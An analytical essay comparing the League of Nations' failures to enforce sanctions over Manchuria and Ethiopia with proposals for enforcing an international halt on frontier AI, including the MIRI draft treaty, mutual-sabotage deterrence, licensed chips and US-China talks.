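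Daryl Press reached a related conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which examines German decisions in 1938–39 and two groups of Cold War crises. He found that leaders judged whether a threat was credible by looking at the other side's military power and its interests in the dispute, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. In 1938, for example, senior German generals feared that Britain and France would fight for Czechoslovakia, although both had accepted the occupation of the Rhineland and the annexation of Austria.

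The best-known evidence against Press is Hitler's speech to German commanders in August 1939, in which he called his enemies little worms and said he had seen them at Munich. He seems to be judging them by their past conduct. Press replies that Hitler also cited British and French military weakness at length. But Hitler may have had more than one reason, and he was trying to reassure his generals, so the speech doesn't settle the question.

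Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged the sceptics in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They pointed out that a government may consider an opponent's record when deciding whether to start a crisis, and that studies of crises already under way can easily miss this effect. Using data on many international disputes, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. However, weakness may lead a state both to back down and to attract challenges, and no statistical measure of power fully removes this problem.

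The League's failure in Ethiopia probably had little effect on Japan. Its leaders had already taken Manchuria without facing sanctions, and the war of 1937 grew out of a local clash near Peking. The evidence about the League's supporters is much better, because their governments put their loss of confidence in writing. Belgium also gave up its military ties with France and returned to neutrality, which its king announced in October 1936. German rearmament and the remilitarization of the Rhineland influenced these governments too, but the declaration of July 1936 was explicitly about how members had applied the Covenant.

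### Bad design, bad leadership or an impossible task?

Chamberlain's speech outlined what scholars now call the realist explanation, that states will not run serious risks for a general principle. The British historian E. H. Carr developed it in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He argued that Britain, France and other satisfied powers had presented their own interest in keeping the existing order as everyone's interest in peace. States that wanted to change that order did not share this interest, and even the states that benefited from it would defend it only where their own security was involved.

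John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, made the argument more systematically in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He argued that collective security works only if states give up force as a way of changing the existing order, join automatically against any aggressor, and trust the others to do the same. He thinks states have good reason not to do so, because the aggressor may be a friend, each state would like others to carry the burden, and a state that relies on its partners may not survive if they fail to act.

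Britain's conduct in 1935 fits much of the realist account, because Britain doubted French support and wanted Italy's help against Germany. Realism is less useful for explaining why governments imposed sanctions at all, since most of them lost exports and had no stake in East Africa. Some seem to have believed that the rule against aggression protected them too, and they were willing to lose some trade to uphold it, though not to risk a war.

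F. P. Walters, in his history of the League, blamed the governments that directed it, especially Britain and France. Lloyd George had made a similar argument in parliament in June 1936, saying that the League's constitution needed no changes and that members only had to carry through what they had started. On this view, if Britain had committed early to oil sanctions and had its fleet ready to meet an Italian attack, the other members would have followed.

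White's review of what lawyers wrote about the Covenant between the wars supports this position. He finds that its rules left room for effective action if members wanted it. For example, no voting rule stopped members from adding oil to the sanctions on Italy. The rules did more harm over Manchuria, where Japan could use the unanimity rule to block a deadline.

Arnold McNair, one of the lawyers White discusses, saw a different flaw. He wrote in 1936 that a system that made force collective but gave states no collective way to revise the status quo was "certain to fail". His argument is close to Carr's criticism, though McNair continued to support the League. It is less persuasive for Ethiopia, because Italy was trying to take an independent country and had no unjust frontier to correct.

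Replying to the realists in articles of 1991 and 1995, Charles and Clifford Kupchan argued that collective security could work through a small group of great powers consulting and acting together, as in nineteenth-century Europe, without an automatic commitment from every state. They held that open co-operation would still deter an aggressor better than each state balancing alone. They also pointed out that the governments that failed to act through the League in the 1930s were slow to form alliances against Germany as well. But their scheme requires great powers with broadly compatible ideas of an acceptable order. Germany, Italy and Japan rejected the existing order in 1935, so by this test better institutions alone would not have been enough.

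For Ethiopia, the argument is mainly about what Britain could reasonably have risked. Redrafting Article 16 would not have brought in the United States or repaired Malta's anti-aircraft defences. Firmer leadership might have stopped Italy, but only if ministers had been willing to risk war, which they judged to be against Britain's interests. Italy went to war with Britain anyway in June 1940, when Germany was defeating France, and this makes the caution of 1935 look like a worse choice than it did at the time.

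### What the drafters of the UN Charter changed

The governments that wrote the United Nations Charter in 1944–45 removed many of the choices that League members had kept for themselves. They concentrated enforcement in a Security Council whose decisions all members must carry out.

| | League Covenant as members applied it | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| What allows enforcement | A "resort to war" in breach of the Covenant | A threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression |
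| Who decides that this has happened | Each member for itself | The Security Council |
| Economic sanctions | Each government adopts what it accepts | The Council can order every member to apply them |
| Military measures | The Council can only recommend them | The Council can take them, using forces that members agree to supply |
| Great power accused of aggression | Other members can find against it without its consent | A permanent member can block the decision |

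The Security Council does not have to find that a war exists before it acts. Its military scheme never worked as planned because members did not make the agreements to supply it with forces. The Council has instead authorised willing states to use their own forces.

The last row covers the veto. Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States received permanent seats on the Security Council, and any of them can block a decision on enforcement. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but may vote on sanctions or force against itself. According to White, even the duty to abstain has barely affected the permanent members in practice, because the Council also decides whether a dispute exists and who the parties are. He thinks the Covenant was potentially the stronger treaty in this respect.

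Smaller states attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. The great powers answered that they would have to supply most of the force and could not accept being ordered into a war they opposed. The American senator Tom Connally told the delegates that without the veto there would be no Charter, and tore up a copy of the draft. The League of Nations (1938) had defended the permanent seats on its Council in a similar way, explaining in a booklet that the great powers would carry the heaviest responsibilities, above all when members applied sanctions.

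The drafters of the UN Charter included the veto partly to secure the membership of the great powers. The American Senate, which had rejected the League, approved the Charter by 89 votes to two, and the Soviet Union also joined. In exchange, the drafters gave up any promise to enforce the rules against the five permanent members. They had reason to think such a promise would be false, since coercing one of these states could lead to another world war. But a small country threatened by a permanent member could expect even less protection under the Charter than Ethiopia could under the Covenant.

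The new system can act quickly when the permanent members do not object. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council ordered an almost complete embargo on trade with Iraq, including its oil. The embargo did not make Iraq withdraw, and a coalition led by the United States expelled its army early the next year. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and vetoed a resolution against itself the following day. The United States, the European Union and their partners imposed sanctions without the Council, and each government again decided for itself what to stop selling and buying.

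## How proposals to halt frontier AI would be enforced

No international treaty caps or halts frontier AI, but researchers have published designs for one. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It came out in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their treaty would halt work towards it until it was safe to continue, which might take decades. They accept that governments are not yet willing to agree to this.

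### Limits on training and chips

The main limits in the MIRI draft apply to the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²² operations, but within the limits above | Allowed if inspectors from both the United States and China approve it in writing |
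| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |

Some developers had already used more computation than the top limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴.

Members would have 120 days to register every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and to place it in a declared building where inspectors could check how the owner was using it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the proposal's assumptions, they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone who left a group of that size unregistered could not break the main limit quickly.

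This margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years of such progress, 16 chips could do in nine days what had taken them two years. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Governments would find the research ban the hardest part to check, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can have a useful idea without leaving much trace.

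### Who would decide that a member had cheated

National intelligence services would do much of the detection, with help from inspectors and from whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. A Coalition Technical Body would collect the evidence and pass all of it to Washington and Beijing. The legal test for a breach is fairly clear, because any unauthorised work above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. A government could not avoid a finding of breach by calling the work something else, as Japan did with its war in Manchuria.

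The judges would be an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. A medium-sized training run would need both countries' approval, which favours caution, but requiring agreement favours the accused when the Council considers an accusation, because either country could block action.

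If another member suspected a secret project in the United States, the American government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation was unconvincing, the accuser could ask the Council for an inspection at short notice. The inspection could go ahead only if the United States, as a Council member, agreed to it, and the United States would then have a say in choosing the inspectors. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, because the draft does not exclude the accused from the vote. China could do the same, but a member without a Council seat could not. Japan blocked the League Council's deadline in much the same way in October 1931.

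### Penalties

If the Council found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. None of these penalties is automatic. Members would not have to join the sanctions, and the draft does not commit them to share the resulting losses.

Article XII of the draft would let any member with credible evidence of a serious violation bypass the Council and take Protective Actions alone, against another member or a non-member. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or use military force against AI hardware. It would have to announce its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory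 or try to change the other state's government. The remaining members would promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules.

The Council would review each action afterwards, but that review would also require consensus. The United States could therefore block a ruling against itself if it attacked a data centre without good reason.

The draft's procedure is therefore workable against most countries, because the United States and China could agree to act against them and have the power to do so. If either of these two violated the agreement, the other would have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how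 a great power would respond. A government whose data centres were under attack would have little reason to keep its promise not to retaliate.

Some other rules come closer to an automatic penalty. If the Technical Body could not verify how an owner was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off. Factories could not make AI chips until inspectors could track them, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. These rules would apply without a new vote on punishment, but each would depend on the owner or its government obeying.

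### Leaving the treaty

Under the proposal, a member could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to remove its registered chips and chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them, and it would still be subject to Protective Actions after leaving. This is much stricter than the League's rule, which let Japan leave after two years and keep Manchuria. But a great power that had decided to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips first. The proposal acknowledges this problem, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

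### Objections to a halt

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang criticised a moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), eight months before the MIRI draft appeared. They argued that armed forces want the dangerous AI abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, so rivals would be unlikely to stop together. They also argued that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

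The MIRI draft largely answers the last two criticisms, since it includes detailed inspections and an explicit threat of force. Its answer to the first is much weaker. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept a halt once they understand the danger, but a leader could believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still fear a rival's superintelligence more.

Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that a violator could move too fast. The draft lets countries keep their AI chips so that people can go on using existing models. Under the paper's assumptions about chip performance, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 28 hours. Other governments might have little time to respond, although passing the limit is not the same as building superintelligence. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade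 or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues concluded that the benefits of keeping the chips outweighed the risk, provided that monitoring was strong and governments were willing to act.

Monitoring would also become harder as existing models improved. Inspectors can detect the training of a new model more easily than the use of an existing one for forbidden research. The paper does not treat this as a major concern, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. That reason is weaker for the more capable models of late 2026.

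Critics may also worry about governments gaining the power to track chips and question researchers. The paper accepts that a state could abuse these powers, but considers it a greater danger that a handful of people might control a superintelligence.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that great powers deter one another directly. If one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI when they published the strategy.

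Rivals would begin with spying and could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally military strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. Each would decide for itself when a project had become too dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation largely exists already, because data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building a large one underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

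They suggest that governments could make the stand-off safer by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals would not attack ordinary AI services by mistake. Governments could also agree on switches for jointly shutting down projects.

Ideally, the halt would end when better relations eventually allowed the powers to develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision. Unlike MIRI's plan, the proposal sets no numerical limit, so a state would have to guess how much progress its rivals would tolerate.

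*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising in some respects but warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI development rather than stop it for good. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), adds that governments may misjudge how far their rivals have got.

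The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is usually obvious. Under MAIM, a government has to strike before its rival has done any harm, acting on intelligence that may be wrong.

### A shared project or locks on chips

Another group of proposals would give the most advanced AI work to one international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the idea to the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. Bernard Baruch, who presented it, insisted that no state should be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. A shared AI project would face the same dispute over vetoes if a member secretly continued its own work.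 Scher and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an international body would not know how to make superintelligence safe either.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a cap on computing power. He would set the limit for training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's figure, and enforce it through law and chip design.

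Scher and colleagues describe a multilateral version of this second idea as a possible addition to their treaty. Manufacturers would build locks into all new AI chips, and the chips would work only while several governments kept approving their licences. If one country left the treaty, the others could withhold approval and its chips would shut down. This would be the nearest thing to an automatic penalty, because the violator would need other governments' help to keep its chips running, whereas the League had to persuade about fifty governments to stop trading with an aggressor.

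The locks would have to be secure against a government that has the chips. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that developing such locks would take two to five years. Chips made earlier would need refitting, and a country with its own chip factories could make chips without locks. The United States and China would also each have to let the other switch off part of its economy, which neither is likely to accept easily.

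| | MIRI draft | Mutual sabotage | Licensed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a breach? | Intelligence services, inspectors and whistleblowers | Each rival's intelligence services | The licensing governments |
| Who decides? | The United States and China by consensus, or any member acting alone | Each rival | Each licensing government |
| What is the penalty? | Loss of hardware, sanctions, then sabotage or force | Sabotage, then force | The violator's chips stop working |
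| Is it automatic? | Mostly not | No | Nearly, once a government withholds approval |
| What if the violator is the United States or China? | It can block the Council, but the other can act alone | The other decides whether to attack | The other can withhold approval, but only for chips with locks |

### Who makes the chips

All these plans depend on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designed the vast majority of them in 2025. Taiwan's TSMC made around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and probably only two or three factories could use the process behind most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need.

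The United States already uses this position against China. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and tightened the rules over the next two years. Commercial interests then worked against the controls. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules, but allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the American government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The controls slow a competitor and can bring in money, and the United States has not offered to lift them in return for a halt.

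China has been building its own supply of AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That was a small share of world production, but enough to matter for a halt. Scher and colleagues count a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s among the very largest. Huawei's chips were less powerful than H100s, but far fewer would be enough to break the proposed training limit. An embargo could therefore keep China behind in AI while leaving it able to train models above that limit.

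A coalition trying to stop the United States would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and the countries that make memory chips to act against a government that several of them depend on for defence. Taiwan is also a problem for any treaty that includes China, which claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

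### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks but not a halt. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the official announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China called it an AI dialogue. The White House's name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

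In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times also reported. The dialogue between the two countries includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

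The incident channel is also vague. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two countries reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

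The United Nations has done less to restrain the great powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, but gave neither the power to inspect data centres or punish states.

The incident channel resembles an early step in the MIRI plan. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could begin with declarations and secure communication, then give each other notice of large training runs, and accept binding limits only later. The terms announced in September 2026 include the communication but not the advance notice. If an American or Chinese company started a dangerous training run now, its government would not have to tell the other before something went wrong, and might not have to afterwards.

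## Where the comparison with frontier AI holds and where it fails

Writers on AI governance rarely mention the League of Nations. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, mentions it only to argue that new international institutions usually follow a disaster, as the League followed the First World War. Writers compare AI to nuclear weapons much more often, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also lists proposals modelled on bodies for civil aviation, climate science and particle physics. No prominent argument for or against a halt seems to draw on Manchuria or Abyssinia, so any lesson from them for AI is an inference from the historical record.

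How far the League's problems would recur depends on who breaks the halt. The United States and China together could put far more pressure on a small country than the League put on Italy. Enforcement would be hard if China broke the halt and the United States led the response, or if the United States broke it.

### Deciding that there has been a breach

League members could avoid imposing sanctions by declining to find a breach. The MIRI draft's numerical limit would make this harder, but governments could still dispute the facts. Nobody doubted in 1931 that Japanese troops were in Mukden, whereas a government accused of illegal training could say that its data centre was only running existing models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring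 it. A government that did not want to act could use this uncertainty as an excuse, much as League members used the undefined word "war".

Members' freedom to choose their own response was less of an obstacle in October 1935, when Britain wanted sanctions and the Assembly's president counted silence as agreement. An AI treaty could use a similar rule, under which inspectors' findings would stand unless members rejected them. Since 1995, World Trade Organization (WTO) trade rulings have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But a great power willing to damage the institution can disable even a nearly automatic procedure, as the United States did by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in 2019.

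### Oil in 1935 and chips in 2026

The League could not rely on an oil embargo because the United States, outside the League, had plenty of oil to sell. If China broke an AI halt, the United States would be leading the embargo, and it is also China's main outside supplier of AI chips. Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The article also reports that SMIC, China's top chipmaker, was working at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year. No other country has spare advanced chips on the scale of America's spare oil in 1935. If the United States broke the halt, however, the embargo would have to target the country that designs most of the chips.

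| | Oil for Italy, 1935–36 | Advanced chips for China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How long a purchase lasts | Until Italy burns it | Several years |
| Stocks | Less than three months of normal use | Every chip already installed |
| Substitutes | Alcohol for some petrol, very little for fuel oil | Chinese chips, rented computing power abroad, better training methods |
| Conduct of sellers | Large companies promised to keep supplying Italy | Nvidia stopped sales that Washington had approved |

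The most important difference is that a country uses up its oil. An oil embargo would eventually have stopped Italian lorries, but a chip embargo leaves every installed chip running, so it limits future projects more than it interrupts current ones. Stockpiling is therefore a bigger problem with chips than it was with oil. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's Executive Council cap yearly chip production, so that no member could build up a surplus and then leave.

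Governments can cut off rented computing power much faster. In November 2026, the United States barred data centres abroad from providing Chinese firms with significant computing power without a licence. At the time, overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to those firms. Within three days of the announcement, Tencent warned that its next models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its expansion plans. The measure is closer to closing the Suez Canal than to an oil embargo, because it denies the target the use of something it does not control.

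The sellers have also behaved differently. Nvidia reportedly stopped selling AI chips to China despite US approval (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a degree of restraint that American oil exporters did not show in 1935. One dominant company is also easier to pressure politically than many competing exporters. But chips still reach China through other countries. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that China has received restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to roughly a million H100s.

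Part of the evidence is in trade statistics, which suggest that servers reach China through third countries. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. The figures include ordinary servers, which the controls do not cover. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $400,000 each on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

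China has also refused some chips to help its own industry. According to Kok and colleagues, Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Mussolini also wanted self-sufficiency, but Italy had almost no oil. China can make AI chips, although they are less advanced and it makes too few of them, so an embargo is likely to weaken as its factories improve.

Better training methods can substitute for computing power, whereas Italy in 1935 had no comparable way to reduce the fuel its army's lorries needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind most current language models), cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

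### Needing the violator and fearing it

Britain and France held back in 1935 partly because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. A coalition against the United States would face the same problem, since several of the countries that supply its chips rely on it for defence. The United States and China would also need each other to sustain the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. If the United States caught China in a modest violation, punishing China could therefore destroy the arrangement that restrained everyone else. France faced a similar choice in March 1936, when it feared that an oil embargo would end Italy's guarantee of the German frontier.

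The fear of war would be stronger than in 1935. British commanders expected to beat Italy, whereas no government can expect a good outcome from a nuclear war. Farrell, who draws lessons from the Abyssinian crisis for Western policy on Ukraine, names Russia's nuclear weapons as a constraint that did not exist in 1935. Withdrawing rented computing power or chip licences is less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre, but the target might still see the withdrawal as an attack.

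Another danger is that a state might attack hastily. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* warns that crippling a rival's AI projects might look like a state's safest option. No League member had a comparable reason to attack Italy in 1935.

### Differences that help or hinder enforcement

An AI project is easier to hide than an invading army, which makes enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An article in Persuasion argues that governments could monitor a ban because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) accepts that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so it concentrates on hardware.

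However, a treaty's terms can make up for some of this secrecy. The League watched Italy ship an army to East Africa for eight months, but Article 16 did not apply until Italy went to war. An AI treaty can forbid preparations as well, by making it a violation to own a large unregistered cluster of chips.

Japan and Italy had permanent seats on the League Council, but Britain was stronger than Italy and had no plans to attack Ethiopia itself. In an AI halt, the two states best able to punish a violation are also the two most likely to commit one, which makes enforcement much harder. They would have good reason to watch each other closely, but if both cheated, nobody else could do much about it.

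**No victim would appeal for help.** China appealed to the League three days after the Mukden explosion, and Ethiopia appealed nine months before Italy invaded. An illegal training run takes no territory, so the accusation would probably come from a rival, whose motives other states might distrust. On the other hand, governments could not settle the dispute by giving away a third country's land, as Hoare and Laval tried to do, though they might let the violator keep a model it had already trained, leaving everyone exposed to the risk. On balance, the lack of a victim makes enforcement harder, because a bad settlement is only a danger once someone has brought a case.

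**Prevention matters much more for AI than it did for the League, because a finished model can be copied.** Both conquests were eventually reversed, when Ethiopia regained its capital in 1941 and China regained Manchuria after 1945. But an AI developer can send copies of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to other sites or publish them. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Seizing hardware would still help, because running many copies takes a lot of chips. Continuing sanctions after a model has been copied, though, would be less useful than continuing them against Italy could have been in June 1936, when Lloyd George still hoped to recover some of Ethiopia's independence.

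**Private firms develop most frontier AI.** Chesterman points out that a few companies make many of the important decisions about frontier AI, but that states still have strong powers over companies and markets. A government that wanted to honour a halt could close a project by law, whereas the Japanese cabinet in 1931 could not control its own army. Employees might also help enforce a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. A secret project would need some of these people, and any of them could report it.

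But the firms also create a strong commercial case against a halt. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* notes that companies did not sell nuclear weapons for profit during the Cold War, whereas AI is useful for programming, drug discovery and much else. The MIRI draft would reduce the commercial loss by letting people go on using existing models. Private control makes enforcement easier if the government wants to comply, but a reluctant government can use the commercial case as a reason not to, which makes enforcement harder.

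**Governments enforcing an AI halt might believe that their own survival was at stake.** No British minister thought that about Ethiopia. This belief would make governments more willing to accept losses, which is the biggest advantage an AI coalition could have over the League, but also more willing to use force on weak evidence.

### A worked example of the timing

As with conquest, a penalty can prevent a violation only if it hurts the violator before the violation is complete. Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, on 100,000 H100s. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, training takes 117 days.

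In the base case, other governments take 30 days to detect the project and 46 days to agree on a penalty and apply it, which is how long League members took in 1935. They can then switch off the chips within a day, whereas an embargo on new chips would take 365 days to hurt enough to change the offending government's mind. The 30-day and 365-day figures are invented.

| Case | Days the project needs | Days to detect, decide and hurt | In time? |
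|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: switching off the chips | 117 | 30 + 46 + 1 = 77 | Yes |
| Embargo on new chips | 117 | 30 + 46 + 365 = 441 | No |
| Switch-off, with 90 days to detect | 117 | 90 + 46 + 1 = 137 | No |
| Switch-off, but better methods need a third of the operations | 39 | 30 + 46 + 1 = 77 | No |
| The same, with a decision in 7 days | 39 | 30 + 7 + 1 = 38 | Barely |
| Switch-off, but the project has a million chips | 12 | 30 + 46 + 1 = 77 | No |
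| Embargo, but the project has only 10,000 chips and takes 180 days to detect | 1,170 | 180 + 46 + 365 = 591 | Yes |
| Embargo, but 365 days of illegal building come first | 482 | 30 + 46 + 365 = 441 | Yes |

Ordinary trade penalties are too slow once a large data centre is running. Even an immediate switch-off fails if detection is slow or the project is very large. In the table's last case, the embargo works in time because building the data centre is itself a breach and other governments discover it early. The embargo might hurt sooner than assumed in the table, since the builders would still be waiting for their chips. Smaller projects leave more time but are harder to find.

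A "yes" in the table means only that the penalty arrives in time, and the violator might still endure or evade it. League members could follow the Italian advance on a map, but governments enforcing an AI halt would not know their deadline, because nobody knows how many computing operations it would take to build superintelligence. They might have to act on the shortest plausible estimate and could end up attacking a harmless project.

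### Could a halt bind a great power?

Sceptics can point out that Italy conquered Abyssinia even though Italy was one of the weaker great powers, attacked openly, and relied on imported fuel and a canal that Britain could close. The United States and China have nuclear weapons and far larger economies, and they could hide some of their AI work. On this evidence, a coalition that needed to coerce either of them would probably fail.

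*‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support* (2025) argues that a system in which the major powers unite against any violator "was never alive". The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* is also sceptical of treaties. It says that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that American power did more than the treaty to hold others back. The treaty also let five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while they negotiated about disarmament, whereas a halt to frontier AI would require the leading powers themselves to stop.

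The best reply is that the League asked governments to take risks for another country's independence, while under a halt they would be protecting themselves. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its plan to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany in the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual output. Britain's conduct supports this reply, since it would not risk war over Ethiopia in 1935 but declared war on Germany four years later.

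A halt might also work without coercing either great power. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and allowed thirteen years of inspections, because each wanted the other's missiles gone. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. Such a treaty can restrain great powers for decades, but only while both think it serves them.

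A serious weakness of the wartime comparison is that Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. They had negotiated in the summer of 1939, when the danger was already plain, but failed to agree. If leaders need a comparable shock before they accept a halt, that shock may come after someone has built the dangerous system. MIRI acknowledges the possible objection that the threat from AI is not clear, external or possible to defeat, but expects the threat to become clearer with time.

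*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with the MIRI draft that a halt is realistic if leaders come to believe in the danger. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks many safety advocates are wrong to treat the issue as a coordination problem. Coordination helps when governments already want a halt and are waiting for one another, but it does little when they don't want one.

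The League's record cannot settle this disagreement, because no leading member thought the conquest of Ethiopia threatened its own existence. The record is strong evidence that a halt would fail if its members regarded AI as one serious problem among several, which is roughly how Britain and France regarded Italian aggression.

### Misusing the 1930s

Political leaders have often used the 1930s as a guide, with mixed results. President Harry Truman recalled in his memoirs that he thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The United States intervened and saved South Korea. But remembering the 1930s did not help Truman foresee that China would enter the war when American troops approached its border.

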